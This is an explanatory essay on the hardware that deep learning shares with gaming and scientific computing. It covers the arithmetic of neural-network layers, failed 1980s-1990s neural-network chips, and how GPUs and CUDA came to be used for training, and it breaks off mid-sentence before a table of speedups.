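# The hardware AI shares with gaming, cryptocurrency and scientific computing

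## What neural networks need from a computer

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and for most of the field's history researchers did it on equipment that other industries had paid for. Video-game players bought graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Government laboratories paid for ways of joining thousands of processors, web companies built the large data centers, and for some years cryptocurrency miners bought the same GPUs as gamers. By 2026, AI had become the chip industry's leading source of demand.

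A *shared prerequisite* is a technology that AI and at least one unrelated market both need, such as an advanced chip factory. Would deep learning have come later, and by how much, if other markets had not paid for its hardware? *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Shared prerequisites also matter for *selective slowing*, which means slowing AI by holding back the growth of its computing while leaving other computing roughly as it would have been. Can governments or companies do that, or would the harm to gaming, science and other computing (the *collateral effect*) be too large?

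### The arithmetic of one layer

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer holds 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million weights. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total, which takes 1,000 multiply-adds. All 1,000 outputs take 1 million multiply-adds, or 2 million floating-point operations (FLOP), since a multiplication and an addition count separately. This operation is the product of a matrix (the table of weights) and a vector (the list of inputs).

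No output depends on any other, so a machine with 1,000 arithmetic units can give one output to each unit and finish in the time of 1,000 multiply-adds instead of a million. A machine with a million units could do every multiplication in one step and then add up the products in pairs, which takes ten more rounds because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Few calculations split up this easily. In many ordinary programs, each step needs the result of the step before, so extra arithmetic units don't make them faster.

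Training programs usually send a batch of examples through the same weights together, which turns the matrix-vector product into a product of two matrices. A backward pass through the network then computes how the error would change with each weight. As *How to Scale Your Model*'s chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows, the backward pass takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size as the first. The total is 6 FLOP per weight per example, or 6 million for the small layer above. For a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), the rule of thumb is 6 × weights × tokens.

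OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on at least 300 billion tokens, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. By the rule above, its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 running at full speed would need about ten years to do that much computation.

### Three limits on a training run

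Three things limit how fast a neural network runs. The first is the chip's arithmetic rate, which chip makers advertise. The second is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and memory. It matters because a chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and most of a large model's weights sit in separate memory chips. The third is communication between chips, which applies when a model or its training data is spread over several processors. According to the chapter *All About Rooflines* in *How to Scale Your Model*, a computation takes at least as long as the slowest of these processes and at most as long as all three added together.

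Memory speed can severely limit the small layer. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. If it has to fetch the layer's weights from there, at two bytes each, the transfer takes about 600 nanoseconds, while the arithmetic for one example takes about 2, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Processing examples in batches fixes this, because the chip reads the weights once and uses them for every example in the batch. With these figures, arithmetic and memory transfers take equal time at about 720 examples. For much wider layers the number falls to about 300, because the inputs and outputs then add little to the traffic. Matrix multiplication is unusual in allowing this. Doubling the side length of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so large problems use a fast chip better than small ones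 do.

The other operations in a network lack this property, and they take more time than their share of the arithmetic suggests. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed the training of one layer of BERT, a Google language model, on Nvidia GPUs. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic but only 61 percent of the running time. Most of the remaining time was spent moving numbers in and out of memory for operations that involve hardly any calculation. The split depends partly on software. The researchers made the layer train 1.3 times as fast on the same hardware by reorganizing how data moved.

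Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware grew about 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 30-fold. They argue that memory is now the main bottleneck for many AI tasks, especially when running a finished model, which often produces text one token at a time and so cannot always batch its work. In their test on an Intel processor, GPT-2 ran much more slowly than a BERT model that needed about the same amount of arithmetic. *Co-Fabric* (2026), a paper on connecting accelerators, describes the same imbalance in current chips, which can rarely sustain their peak arithmetic rate.

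Communication between chips limits how much a neural network speeds up when more chips are added. Suppose two chips split a matrix multiplication, each taking half of the weights. Each does half the arithmetic but ends up with only a partial sum for every output, so the chips must exchange these sums. Adding more chips reduces the arithmetic each one does, but not the amount of data it must exchange. In a large cluster, the network's delay, bandwidth and coordination become the main constraints, according to *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research agenda for AI hardware. A video game normally runs on one graphics card, so it doesn't need this communication.

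### General and single-purpose chips

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, fetches values from memory, calculates, stores the result and goes on to the next instruction. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* lists word processing, controlling rocket engines and executing bank transactions among the jobs one CPU design can handle. A graphics processing unit (GPU) gives up some speed on step-by-step work in exchange for thousands of arithmetic units that operate together. According to Google Cloud, a GPU is about ten times as fast as a CPU on a typical deep-learning training job. It is still programmable, so the same GPU can draw a game scene, simulate airflow or train a network. Because of that flexibility, its units must keep reading their inputs from on-chip storage and writing results back.

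Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) drops most of the flexibility. Its core is a grid of multiply-add units wired directly to their neighbors. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid and streams the inputs through. Each unit multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the unit beside it and passes the total on. Only finished sums go back to memory. The third version of the TPU has two grids of 128 × 128 units, 32,768 in all, and would process the example layer as 64 tiles. The TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip made for one kind of job.

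Designing a specialized chip like the TPU is risky. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas et al., 2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind, points out that designers must guess what algorithms will look like two or three years ahead, and that the TPU would have been a costly mistake if neural networks had not become widely used. A company selling GPUs to gamers took much less of that risk, because gamers would have bought the chips anyway.

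The boundary has since blurred. Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs, and according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, some GPUs are now used mainly for AI but still have features for other work, such as genomics. Many consumer cards are still optimized for graphics. The term *AI accelerator* covers any chip designed or bought mainly to train or run neural networks, including TPUs and data-center GPUs.

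### Why a new generation of chips needs many buyers

All these chips come from fabs, factories that print circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The fab shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating, etches away the exposed material, and repeats this with new patterns and materials over hundreds of steps. A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology, and newer nodes generally make smaller transistors, the switches that make up circuits. Designers draw a chip for one node, so moving it to a newer one requires new design work and new masks.

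Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year; in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. Moore's law is an observation about an industry, with no physical principle behind it, but it held well for decades. A second regularity made it more valuable. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that smaller transistors could use proportionally less power. The power a transistor spends on switching is roughly

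power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

When every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its former length, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. The new chip has twice the transistors, runs faster and gives off no more heat than the old one.

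Dennard scaling broke down around 2005, when designers could no longer lower the voltage without transistors leaking current while switched off. Clock speeds have hardly risen since. Moore's law continued for a time, so designers still got more transistors with each node and used them to add arithmetic units that work in parallel. This greatly sped up matrix multiplication and graphics but did little for programs that run step by step.

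New nodes also became expensive. The Next Platform reported in *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) that the cost of a leading-edge fab had risen 11 percent a year for 25 years, or almost 14-fold, and that a new one cost about $7 billion in 2017. That is $7,000 per chip if the fab makes a million chips, but $70 if it makes 100 million. Fabs reach the larger volume by making many designs for many customers. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) describes the resulting cycle, in which better and cheaper chips bring in new industries, whose spending pays for the next improvement. For most of that history, AI benefited from the improvements while accounting for a negligible share of the spending.

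The cycle can weaken when shrinking transistors brings smaller gains, because large users then have more reason to order specialized chips. By one consultancy's estimates, reproduced in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) warned that computing could split into a fast lane of applications with their own processors and a slow lane left with general-purpose chips that barely improve.

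### The layers that AI shares

AI shares more than chips with other markets, and a measure that separates AI from other computing at one layer may not do so at another.

- Factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and it makes smartphone chips too, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes. Both depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A limit on machines or new fabs would hit phones and AI together. A limit on particular designs could be much narrower, because each design has its own masks and the fab has to know which customer's chip it is printing.
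- Memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory for AI accelerators, and they also supply phones, cars and game consoles.
- Chip design. Gaming and data-center GPUs have a common ancestry and still overlap, whereas restrictions on TPUs would cost gamers nothing directly.
- Software. Libraries for matrix multiplication serve physicists as well as AI developers, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Selective control looks hardest here.
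- Networks. Fast links between chips matter to AI clusters and scientific supercomputers, and hardly at all to a gaming PC. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on chip-to-chip links among the ways to enforce a cap on computing power.
- Buildings and power. Data centers run web services as well as AI, and a power station supplies whatever is connected to it. The size of a site may reveal more about its use than the type of equipment in it.

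Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI as one possible use of control over computing power, though they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable. They also propose that rules exclude small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. This proposal resembles selective slowing, but it concerns what a rule covers, while selective slowing concerns the rule's effects. A rule could explicitly exempt all game consoles and still make them more expensive if it discouraged memory makers from building factories. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 demand for AI chips raised prices in industries that depend on memory, so a rule that cut AI companies' orders might instead make consoles cheaper for a while.

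## Neural-network machines that failed for want of a market, 1980 to 2000

Before researchers trained neural networks on graphics cards, companies and universities built special hardware for them. The field had revived in the 1980s with the spread of backpropagation (training with a backward pass), and training a large network could take days. Hammerstrom's *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures* (2007) divides the hardware into three groups: analog chips with an algorithm wired into them, more flexible digital chips with many processors, and off-the-shelf chips made for signal processing and multimedia. The off-the-shelf chips won out over the other two groups, which included the CNAPS neural chip that Hammerstrom had presented in 1991 for its maker, Adaptive Solutions.

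Engineers measured the speed of these machines in two units. Connections per second measured how fast a machine ran a trained network, with one multiply-add for each weight. Connection updates per second measured training speed, with each update covering all 6 FLOP of training for one weight.

### A supercomputer that also ran neural networks

Danny Hillis first described the Connection Machine in a 1981 memo at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His company, Thinking Machines, developed it with backing from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, according to Gilliam's study of the agency's parallel computers. The early models had up to 65,536 very simple processors, which all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. This suits the arithmetic of a neural-network layer. Hammerstrom and Tahara were selling a rival product and had no reason to overstate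 the Connection Machine's speed, but a slide in their *CNAPS* (1991) credited it with 40 million connection updates per second, against 7 million for the Cray 2 supercomputer.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Corporation* (2019), DARPA and the Department of Energy cut their purchases from the company in 1991, after critics accused them of favoring it over Cray and other makers. Export laws also kept its most powerful models from foreign buyers. The company was losing money by 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, rejects the usual explanation that cuts in science spending after the Cold War ruined a great company. He argues that it wasted a head start in a promising market.

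Thinking Machines competed for supercomputer buyers, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence about the demand for neural-network hardware. Its switch from custom to standard processors for its last model, the CM-5, is more informative. According to the web history *connection machine*, the company switched because commercial microprocessors were gaining speed much faster.

### Berkeley's machines for speech recognition

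Around 1990, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the nearby International Computer Science Institute built the Ring Array Processor to run large neural networks for speech recognition. It connected commercial signal-processing chips in a ring, in practice up to 64 of them. Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues measured speeds of up to 574 million connections per second, or 106 million updates per second in training.

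The group then designed its own chips. The area of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about a quarter of the silicon of a 32-bit one. *Vector Microprocessors*, a slide deck by group member Krste Asanović, reports that simulations had shown 8-bit by 16-bit multiplication was precise enough for training. A specialized chip could therefore fit more multipliers than a workstation processor built for high-precision arithmetic.

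Asanovic, Beck and colleagues (1992) described a planned chip called SPERT, which was to train at about 100 million updates per second. They estimated that it would be roughly 100 times faster than a SPARCstation 2, a Sun workstation, which implies about 1 million updates per second for the Sun. The group redesigned the chip before building it. In *SPERT-II*, Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues compared the finished version with two mid-1990s workstations, running code they had carefully optimized for each. The table gives training speeds in millions of connection updates per second.

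| Speech network | SPERT-II | Sun SPARCstation 20 (mid-range) | IBM RS/6000-590 (high-end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 42,000 weights | 55.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 |
| Large, about 1.6 million weights | 78.7 | 4.2 | 17.2 |

At these speeds, one pass through a million examples with the large network would take under 6 hours on SPERT-II, 26 hours on the IBM and four and a half days on the Sun. That was an advantage for a speech researcher, but SPERT-II was only 8 to 19 times as fast as a Sun workstation, compared with about 100 times in the projection. On very small networks, all three machines ran at similar speeds.

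The US Navy's research office and ARPA (DARPA's name at the time) paid for most of this work. According to UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997), the project's final report, the group built more than 50 SPERT systems for neural-network researchers, and in the later years each of its own speech researchers had one. The project met its stated goals and ended after five years. SPERT was never a commercial product, and 50 machines were far too few to pay for a new chip every few years.

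### The chips that companies sold

Adaptive Solutions tried to sell a neural chip called CNAPS, which put 11 million transistors on a square inch of silicon. Each chip had 80 small processors but used only 64, so a few defects didn't ruin it. Each processor had 4 kilobytes of memory for weights, and all 64 followed the same instruction.

Hammerstrom and Tahara reported 183 million updates per second for one chip training NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. The IBM workstation that the Berkeley group tested four years later reached about 17 million on the group's speech networks. The comparison is rough because the first figure came from a seller and the second from an independent measurement on a different problem. NETtalk also fitted entirely on the chip, which could hold about 131,000 16-bit weights. Berkeley's large speech network would have needed 13 chips to keep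 its weights in on-chip memory. The alternative was to keep them in outside memory, reached through a connection only 8 bits wide.

The company's listed applications included a Mitsubishi system that read printed Japanese characters. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) mentions that physicists used CNAPS boards to filter data from a particle-collision experiment. These were specialist buyers. According to Hammerstrom, general-purpose chips eventually overtook CNAPS.

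Siemens built a larger machine, SYNAPSE-1, around its MA-16 chip, which multiplied 4 × 4 blocks of 16-bit numbers. A prototype with eight of these chips was running by late 1992 and could compute about 5 billion connections per second. The MA-16 did only part of the work, so the machine also needed ordinary processors and several streams of control instructions that had to stay synchronized. Wawrzynek and colleagues called it complex and expensive, but acknowledged that it might be faster than their own chip on some applications.

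Buyers did not always get the advertised speed. Misra and Saha describe an earlier survey in which researchers ran a small network on two commercial neurocomputers. In most cases, training was either slower than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately faster.

Intel tried analog hardware first. Its ETANN chip stored 10,240 weights as electric charges, multiplied inputs by them in analog circuits and added the results by combining the currents. It processed all the weights in about 5 microseconds, or 2 billion connections per second. The IBM workstation processed 45 million per second in the mid-1990s, but it used 32-bit numbers, and ETANN was accurate to only about 4 bits. The Berkeley group had found that training worked well with 16-bit weights, far more precision than ETANN offered. ETANN couldn't train by itself, and changes in temperature and voltage disturbed its results. Intel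 replaced it with a digital chip, the Ni1000, which was five times as fast but ran only a narrow family of algorithms, and general-purpose chips overtook that too. Carver Mead developed another analog approach at Caltech, and according to Hammerstrom, its most notable commercial success was the first laptop touch pad.

### How a special chip loses its lead

The economics of these projects follow from a short calculation. Suppose a special chip would be 10 times as fast as a CPU on the day its design begins, and takes three years to reach customers. If CPUs double in speed every 18 months, they double twice in those three years. The new chip therefore meets CPUs that are four times as fast as when the project started, and its lead is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. In general,

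lead after *t* months = *S* ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *S* is the lead at the start and *d* is the CPUs' doubling time in months. The lead disappears when *t* = *d* × log₂ *S*. For a tenfold lead that is 18 × 3.32, or about 60 months. Three of those five years have gone on development, so the company has two years to sell the chip before a CPU matches it.

Each doubling of the initial lead adds only 18 months. A chip that started with a 100-fold lead would stay ahead for ten years, seven of them on the market. The time on the market also depends on how fast CPUs improve. Hammerstrom gives a doubling time of 18 to 24 months for desktop chips in the mid-1990s, and at 24 months the chip with a tenfold lead would have more than three and a half years of sales.

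In Berkeley's figures, Sun's workstations went from about 1 million updates per second in the 1992 comparison to between 4 and 7 million in the later one, roughly what the formula predicts for three to four years. SPERT-II was also slower than projected. If CPUs had kept doubling in speed every 18 months, its 4.6-fold lead over the IBM on the large network would have lasted a little over three more years.

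A company can restore its lead by designing a new chip for each generation of manufacturing, but it must pay for the design each time. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, puts the cost of a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million. Chips cost less to design in the early 1990s, but the design cost was still spread over the number sold. A $30 million design adds $30,000 to the price of each chip if 1,000 customers buy one, but $30 if a million do, and CPU makers had a million customers.

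The calculation so far assumes that the customer runs only a neural network. Real programs also had to clean up the input, move data and turn the network's output into an answer, and the special chip did not speed up those parts. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that stays slow limits the gain for the whole. In Hammerstrom's example, a chip makes 20 percent of a speech-recognition program 1,000 times as fast. The whole program then runs 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/1,000) = 1.25 times as fast. A customer could get the same 25 percent gain by waiting about six months for a faster desktop computer. A more flexible chip that speeds up 80 percent of the program 20-fold makes the whole program 4.2 times as fast, a gain equal to about three years of waiting.

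The Berkeley group reached the same conclusion from studying its own speech software, so it gave up very specialized designs. SPERT-II combined fast low-precision multipliers with an ordinary processor on one chip. Intel and AMD soon did something similar in desktop CPUs. Intel's MMX instructions, introduced for graphics and sound, applied one operation to several small numbers at once. Hammerstrom judged that these additions and the rapid gains in CPU speed put an end to most commercial neural chips.

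### Which explanations hold up

Hooker's essay, which argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, offers a different reason. It describes the Connection Machine, a machine called SPACE, the Ring Array Processor and Japan's Fifth Generation project as designed for logic programming, in which a program derives answers from stated facts and rules, and so poorly suited to neural networks. The description fits two of the four, SPACE (short for Symbolic Processing in Associative Computing Elements) and the Japanese project, which did build machines for logic programs. It fits the Connection Machine only in part. Hillis designed that machine in an artificial intelligence laboratory when most of the field worked on symbolic reasoning, but it trained neural networks almost six times as fast as a Cray 2.

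The description is wrong for the Ring Array Processor. The title of the 1992 paper Hooker cites for it includes "for connectionist applications", and "connectionist" was the usual word for neural-network research at the time. Her list also omits CNAPS, SYNAPSE-1 and Intel's two chips, all designed for neural networks. Poor suitability for neural networks therefore cannot explain most of the failures. These machines do support her other explanation, that without a consumer market there were too few buyers to pay for repeated chip designs.

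*Wireless Sensor Networks as Parallel and Distributed Hardware Platform* (2025) blames the failure of neural chips on inflexibility, since nearly all of them were built around one algorithm. That was true of the Ni1000 but much less true of CNAPS, which could run most neural-network algorithms of its day, according to *Back Propagation Implementation*, a paper on programming the chip. CNAPS failed anyway, so the ability to run many neural-network algorithms was not enough to save a chip.

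The evidence that fast general-purpose chips helped cause these failures is stronger, because it comes from several sources. Hammerstrom gives this reason for the failure of the chips he worked on, Thinking Machines acted on it when designing the CM-5, and Berkeley's measurements show special hardware's lead shrinking. Lindsey, in the overview *Neural Networks in Hardware*, also credits the growth in ordinary computing power for the success of neural networks in software, while special hardware sold modestly.

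Each group had to write its own software, which was a burden, though probably a secondary one. Berkeley reduced the work by basing its chip on a standard instruction set, which let it adapt free compilers and debuggers. Programmers could still use the fast multipliers only through special libraries or low-level code. Hammerstrom counts existing software, along with manufacturing volume, among the reasons that off-the-shelf chips won.

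The networks themselves also limited demand for the machines. According to Hammerstrom, progress in neural-network research slowed in the mid-1990s, and existing algorithms didn't scale well to the sizes at which special hardware would have been worthwhile. Berkeley's speech recognizers, which combined neural networks with older statistical methods, performed as well as conventional systems with far fewer parameters. Several companies adopted the approach, but equal performance gave few others a reason to buy a new kind of computer. The group's analog listening chips had a 4 percent error rate on a 13-word telephone vocabulary, against 2 percent for the best conventional software.

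It is hard to tell how far small networks and slow hardware caused these weak results. A machine affordable enough for wide use might have led to better networks, but the sellers could not wait to see whether it would. Specialized chips survived where another market bought them in volume. Hammerstrom gives signal processors and graphics processors as examples.

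## How video games paid for the first deep-learning chips, 1996 to 2012

Graphics chips had the mass market that neural chips lacked. In 1996 the California start-up 3dfx released the Voodoo, one of the first successful 3D cards for PC gamers, and rival companies then brought out faster cards almost every year. These companies designed their cards for games, but drawing a 3D scene takes much the same arithmetic as running a neural network.

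### How a game draws a frame

A game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. Every corner of a triangle, called a vertex, has three coordinates, and the graphics system has to find where that point falls on the screen. It attaches a 1 to the coordinates and multiplies the four numbers by a 4 × 4 matrix. The first of the four outputs is

x′ = a·x + b·y + c·z + d·1

and the other three have the same form with their own coefficients. The values of a, b and c can rotate or enlarge the object, and d moves it sideways. The fourth output, w′, grows with distance from the viewer. The system divides x′ and y′ by it, so distant objects look smaller.

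Multiplying a vertex by a 4×4 matrix takes the same arithmetic as a tiny neural-network layer with four inputs, four outputs and 16 weights. Every vertex of an object goes through the same matrix, just as every example in a training batch goes through the same weights. A character with 10,000 vertices takes 160,000 multiply-adds, and the hardware can process the vertices in any order.

The next stage, rasterization, finds the pixels that each triangle covers and blends the values attached to the three corners across the triangle. If one corner has the value 0 and another has 10, a pixel halfway between them gets 5.

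Shading then gives each pixel its color. The card looks up the surface's color in a stored image, called a texture, and adjusts it for the light. A simple lighting formula calculates brightness by multiplying the three components of the direction the surface faces by the matching components of the light's direction, then adding the products. A screen of 1024 × 768 pixels at 60 frames per second has 47 million pixels to color every second. If objects overlap so that the card colors each pixel twice, at 100 operations each time, it performs more than 9 billion operations per second.

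A neural network's calculations differ from a game's mainly in the length of the sums. Each output of a layer may require adding up a thousand products instead of three or four. The network then passes the sum through a simple curve, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A graphics card handles this last step easily because each output depends only on its own sum.

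### From fixed circuits to programs

The Voodoo only filled in pixels, so the PC's CPU still had to transform the vertices. Nvidia's GeForce 256 took over that work in 1999. Early GPUs had hardwired stages for transforming, lighting and texturing, which kept frame rates high with little memory and power, as the graphics analyst Jon Peddie recounts in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025). A game could supply its own matrices, lights and textures but could not change the formulas applied to them.

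Game studios wanted effects that the built-in formulas couldn't produce, such as rippling water. Nvidia's GeForce 3 (2001) let them write short programs called shaders. A vertex shader runs once for every vertex, and a pixel shader once for every pixel. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard explain in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* that pixel shaders can run fast because each one can only set the four values of its own pixel. No pixel depends on another, so the hardware can work on as many at once as it has units for. Chip makers could use extra transistors to add units, and existing games ran faster without any rewriting.

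Games also brought floating-point numbers to the pixel stage. Early cards stored each color as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is enough for a screen. But longer shaders accumulated rounding errors, and very bright lights exceeded the maximum value. ATI's Radeon 9700 introduced 24-bit floating-point pixel shaders in 2002, and Nvidia's cards offered 32 bits from 2003.

Vertex and pixel shaders still ran on separate sets of processors. A scene with many small triangles kept the vertex units busy while pixel units sat idle, and a scene with a few large triangles did the reverse. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, released in November 2006, replaced both sets with a single pool of 128 processors that could run either kind of shader. In *Part III* of a series on the history of AI processors, Peddie calls this change the hardware precondition for general computing on GPUs. The benefit to games justified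 the change, since fewer units sat idle.

Gamers financed this work. Nvidia's yearly revenue, mostly from graphics chips, rose from $158 million in the fiscal year ending January 1999 to about $3.1 billion in the year ending January 2007. In that last year the company spent about $550 million on research and development. At Hooker's estimate of $30 million to $80 million per chip design, this would have covered about 7 to 18 new chips, whereas the makers of neural chips had struggled to pay for a second.

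### Disguising a network as a picture

Before 2007, anyone using these processors for something other than graphics had to write the calculation as a drawing job. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, did this for a program that found text in images. Their network examined an 11 × 11 window of pixels around each point to decide whether the point belonged to text. The program multiplied a weight matrix W by a matrix X of many inputs as follows.

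1. It stored W and X as two textures, with numbers in place of colors.
2. It told the card to draw a rectangle with one pixel for each number in the answer.
3. It labeled the corners of the rectangle with positions in the textures. The top left corner, for example, got the first row of W and the first column of X, and the top right corner got the first row of W and the last column of X.
4. The card blended these labels across the rectangle, as it would for any triangle, so the pixel in row *i* and column *j* received row *i* of W and column *j* of X.
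5. The pixel shader multiplied that row by that column and added up the products. The resulting "color" was one number of the answer.
6. A second rectangle applied the sigmoid, and the finished picture became the input texture for the next layer.

Oh and Jung ran an already trained neural network about 20 times as fast on a Radeon 9700 Pro as on a CPU. Creating the textures took almost nine-tenths of the card's time, and the multiplication and sigmoid alone took less than a hundredth of the CPU's time. Oh and Jung did not name the CPU or describe its code, so the speedup is hard to compare with later ones. Others programmed neural networks through calls to Microsoft's DirectX graphics software or in hand-tuned GPU assembly code. In a student paper, Gauntt (2010) noted that such programs depended on specific hardware.

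In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues used graphics cards for training. At Microsoft, training a handwriting recognizer took weeks, and at least one of them had worked on several failed projects with analog chips and parallel computers. They wrote that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because it was expensive, had poor software and was soon obsolete. By contrast, a high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and its maker would later release a faster one that ran the same code.

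Their program needed about 20 different shaders to train a two-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Long sums were awkward because pixels cannot share results. The program drew a picture of partial products, then redrew it at smaller and smaller sizes, adding neighboring values each time until one sum remained. The connection between the card and the rest of the computer was also slow, particularly for reading results back, so the weights stayed on the card and the CPU sent training images over in groups of 1,000.

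A GeForce 6800 Ultra graphics card trained a neural network with 1,000 units in its middle layer 3.3 times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4 running ordinary code. Intel's optimized math library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to a factor of 1.5. With 200 units, the Pentium using the library was faster than the card.

The network had about 794,000 weights, and the ordinary Pentium code processed 89 training images per second, or about 71 million weight updates per second. Berkeley's SPERT-II, a neural-network machine from the 1990s, had reached 79 million on its large speech network, so desktop CPUs had nearly caught up with it in about a decade. The GeForce reached about 230 million.

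ATI's Radeon X800 ran even faster than the GeForce, but the networks it trained made about twice as many errors because its numbers were less precise. Each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount, and the Radeon's 24-bit numbers lost changes smaller than about one part in 100,000. The GeForce's 32-bit numbers could record changes more than 100 times smaller, and its networks were as accurate as the CPU's. The Radeon's 24 bits were enough for running a finished network.

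Steinkraus and colleagues also noted that GPUs were speeding up faster than CPUs. The neural chips had failed because their lead over CPUs shrank. If CPUs double in speed every 18 months and GPUs every 12, a GPU's lead doubles every three years, without any payment from AI researchers.

GPUs still brought only modest gains for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the whole image. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, rearranged this sliding into one matrix multiplication. With a good math library, this made a CPU 2.4 to 3 times as fast at recognizing characters. Using a GPU's pixel shaders made recognition 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, so better CPU code accounted for most of the gain. The tests covered handwritten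 digits and a set of 94 Latin characters, according to a summary by the programming site OpenGenus.

### Brook and CUDA

Ian Buck, one of Steinkraus's co-authors, had already been working on a way to program graphics cards without disguising the computation as graphics. In 2004, he and his colleagues at Stanford released Brook, an extension of the C programming language. A Brook programmer put data in arrays called streams and wrote functions called kernels, which the card applied to every element of a stream. (These kernels are unrelated to the filters of a convolutional network.) Brook's compiler turned the streams into textures and the kernels into pixel shaders, so the programmer no longer needed to know any graphics. The hardware still limited each kernel to writing to its own output element and prevented it from sharing intermediate results with kernels running on neighboring elements.

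Buck moved to Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, short for Compute Unified Device Architecture. Nvidia announced it in November 2006 along with the GeForce 8800 GTX and released the programming tools in 2007. CUDA required changes to the chip as well as new software. Programs could now write anywhere in the card's memory, and the processors gained small, fast shared memories.

The GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 processors in 30 groups of eight, and each group had 16 kilobytes of shared memory. A CUDA program divides its job into blocks of threads (small tasks that run side by side) and sends each block to one group. To multiply matrices, a block can load part of the weights into shared memory once, let many threads use them and then combine their partial sums there. A shader program had to do the same work by drawing a series of pictures. The larger memory outside the groups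 was much slower, so arranging the data well was still the hard part of the programming.

Nvidia put CUDA on its GeForce gaming cards as well as on Tesla, a separate line of computing cards without display outputs that began with the C870 in 2007. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has explained in interviews that programmers write for machines that many people already own, and gamers were buying GeForce cards by the million. A student could therefore try CUDA on the card in a gaming PC, and a program written there would also run on a Tesla.

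Hardly any games used CUDA at first, so Nvidia could not easily charge gamers for it. Huang has said that it raised the cost of the company's cards and hurt its profits for years. How much CUDA cost Nvidia is uncertain. The GeForce 8800's chip had 681 million transistors, compared with 278 million in the previous top model, which was made on the same 90-nanometer process, but many of the extra transistors also served games. Nvidia's research spending grew by more than half over the next two years. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from about 46 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2008 to about 34 percent a year later. A recession and a charge of almost $200 million for faulty chips explain part of that fall.

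### Faster training, 2009 to 2011

At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009) used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. Earlier published networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the group wanted 100 million. They kept all the weights on a GTX 280 graphics card throughout training and sent the training examples over in large chunks, because moving data to and from the card often took longer than the calculation.

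The abstract exists in two versions with different results. In one, Raina and colleagues claim a speedup of up to 55 times, and in the other, up to 70. The measurements in the full paper support 70, but only for the largest networks. The comparison machine was a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running a highly optimized math library, a stronger baseline than most of the early studies used. For one layer of a network, the speedups were:

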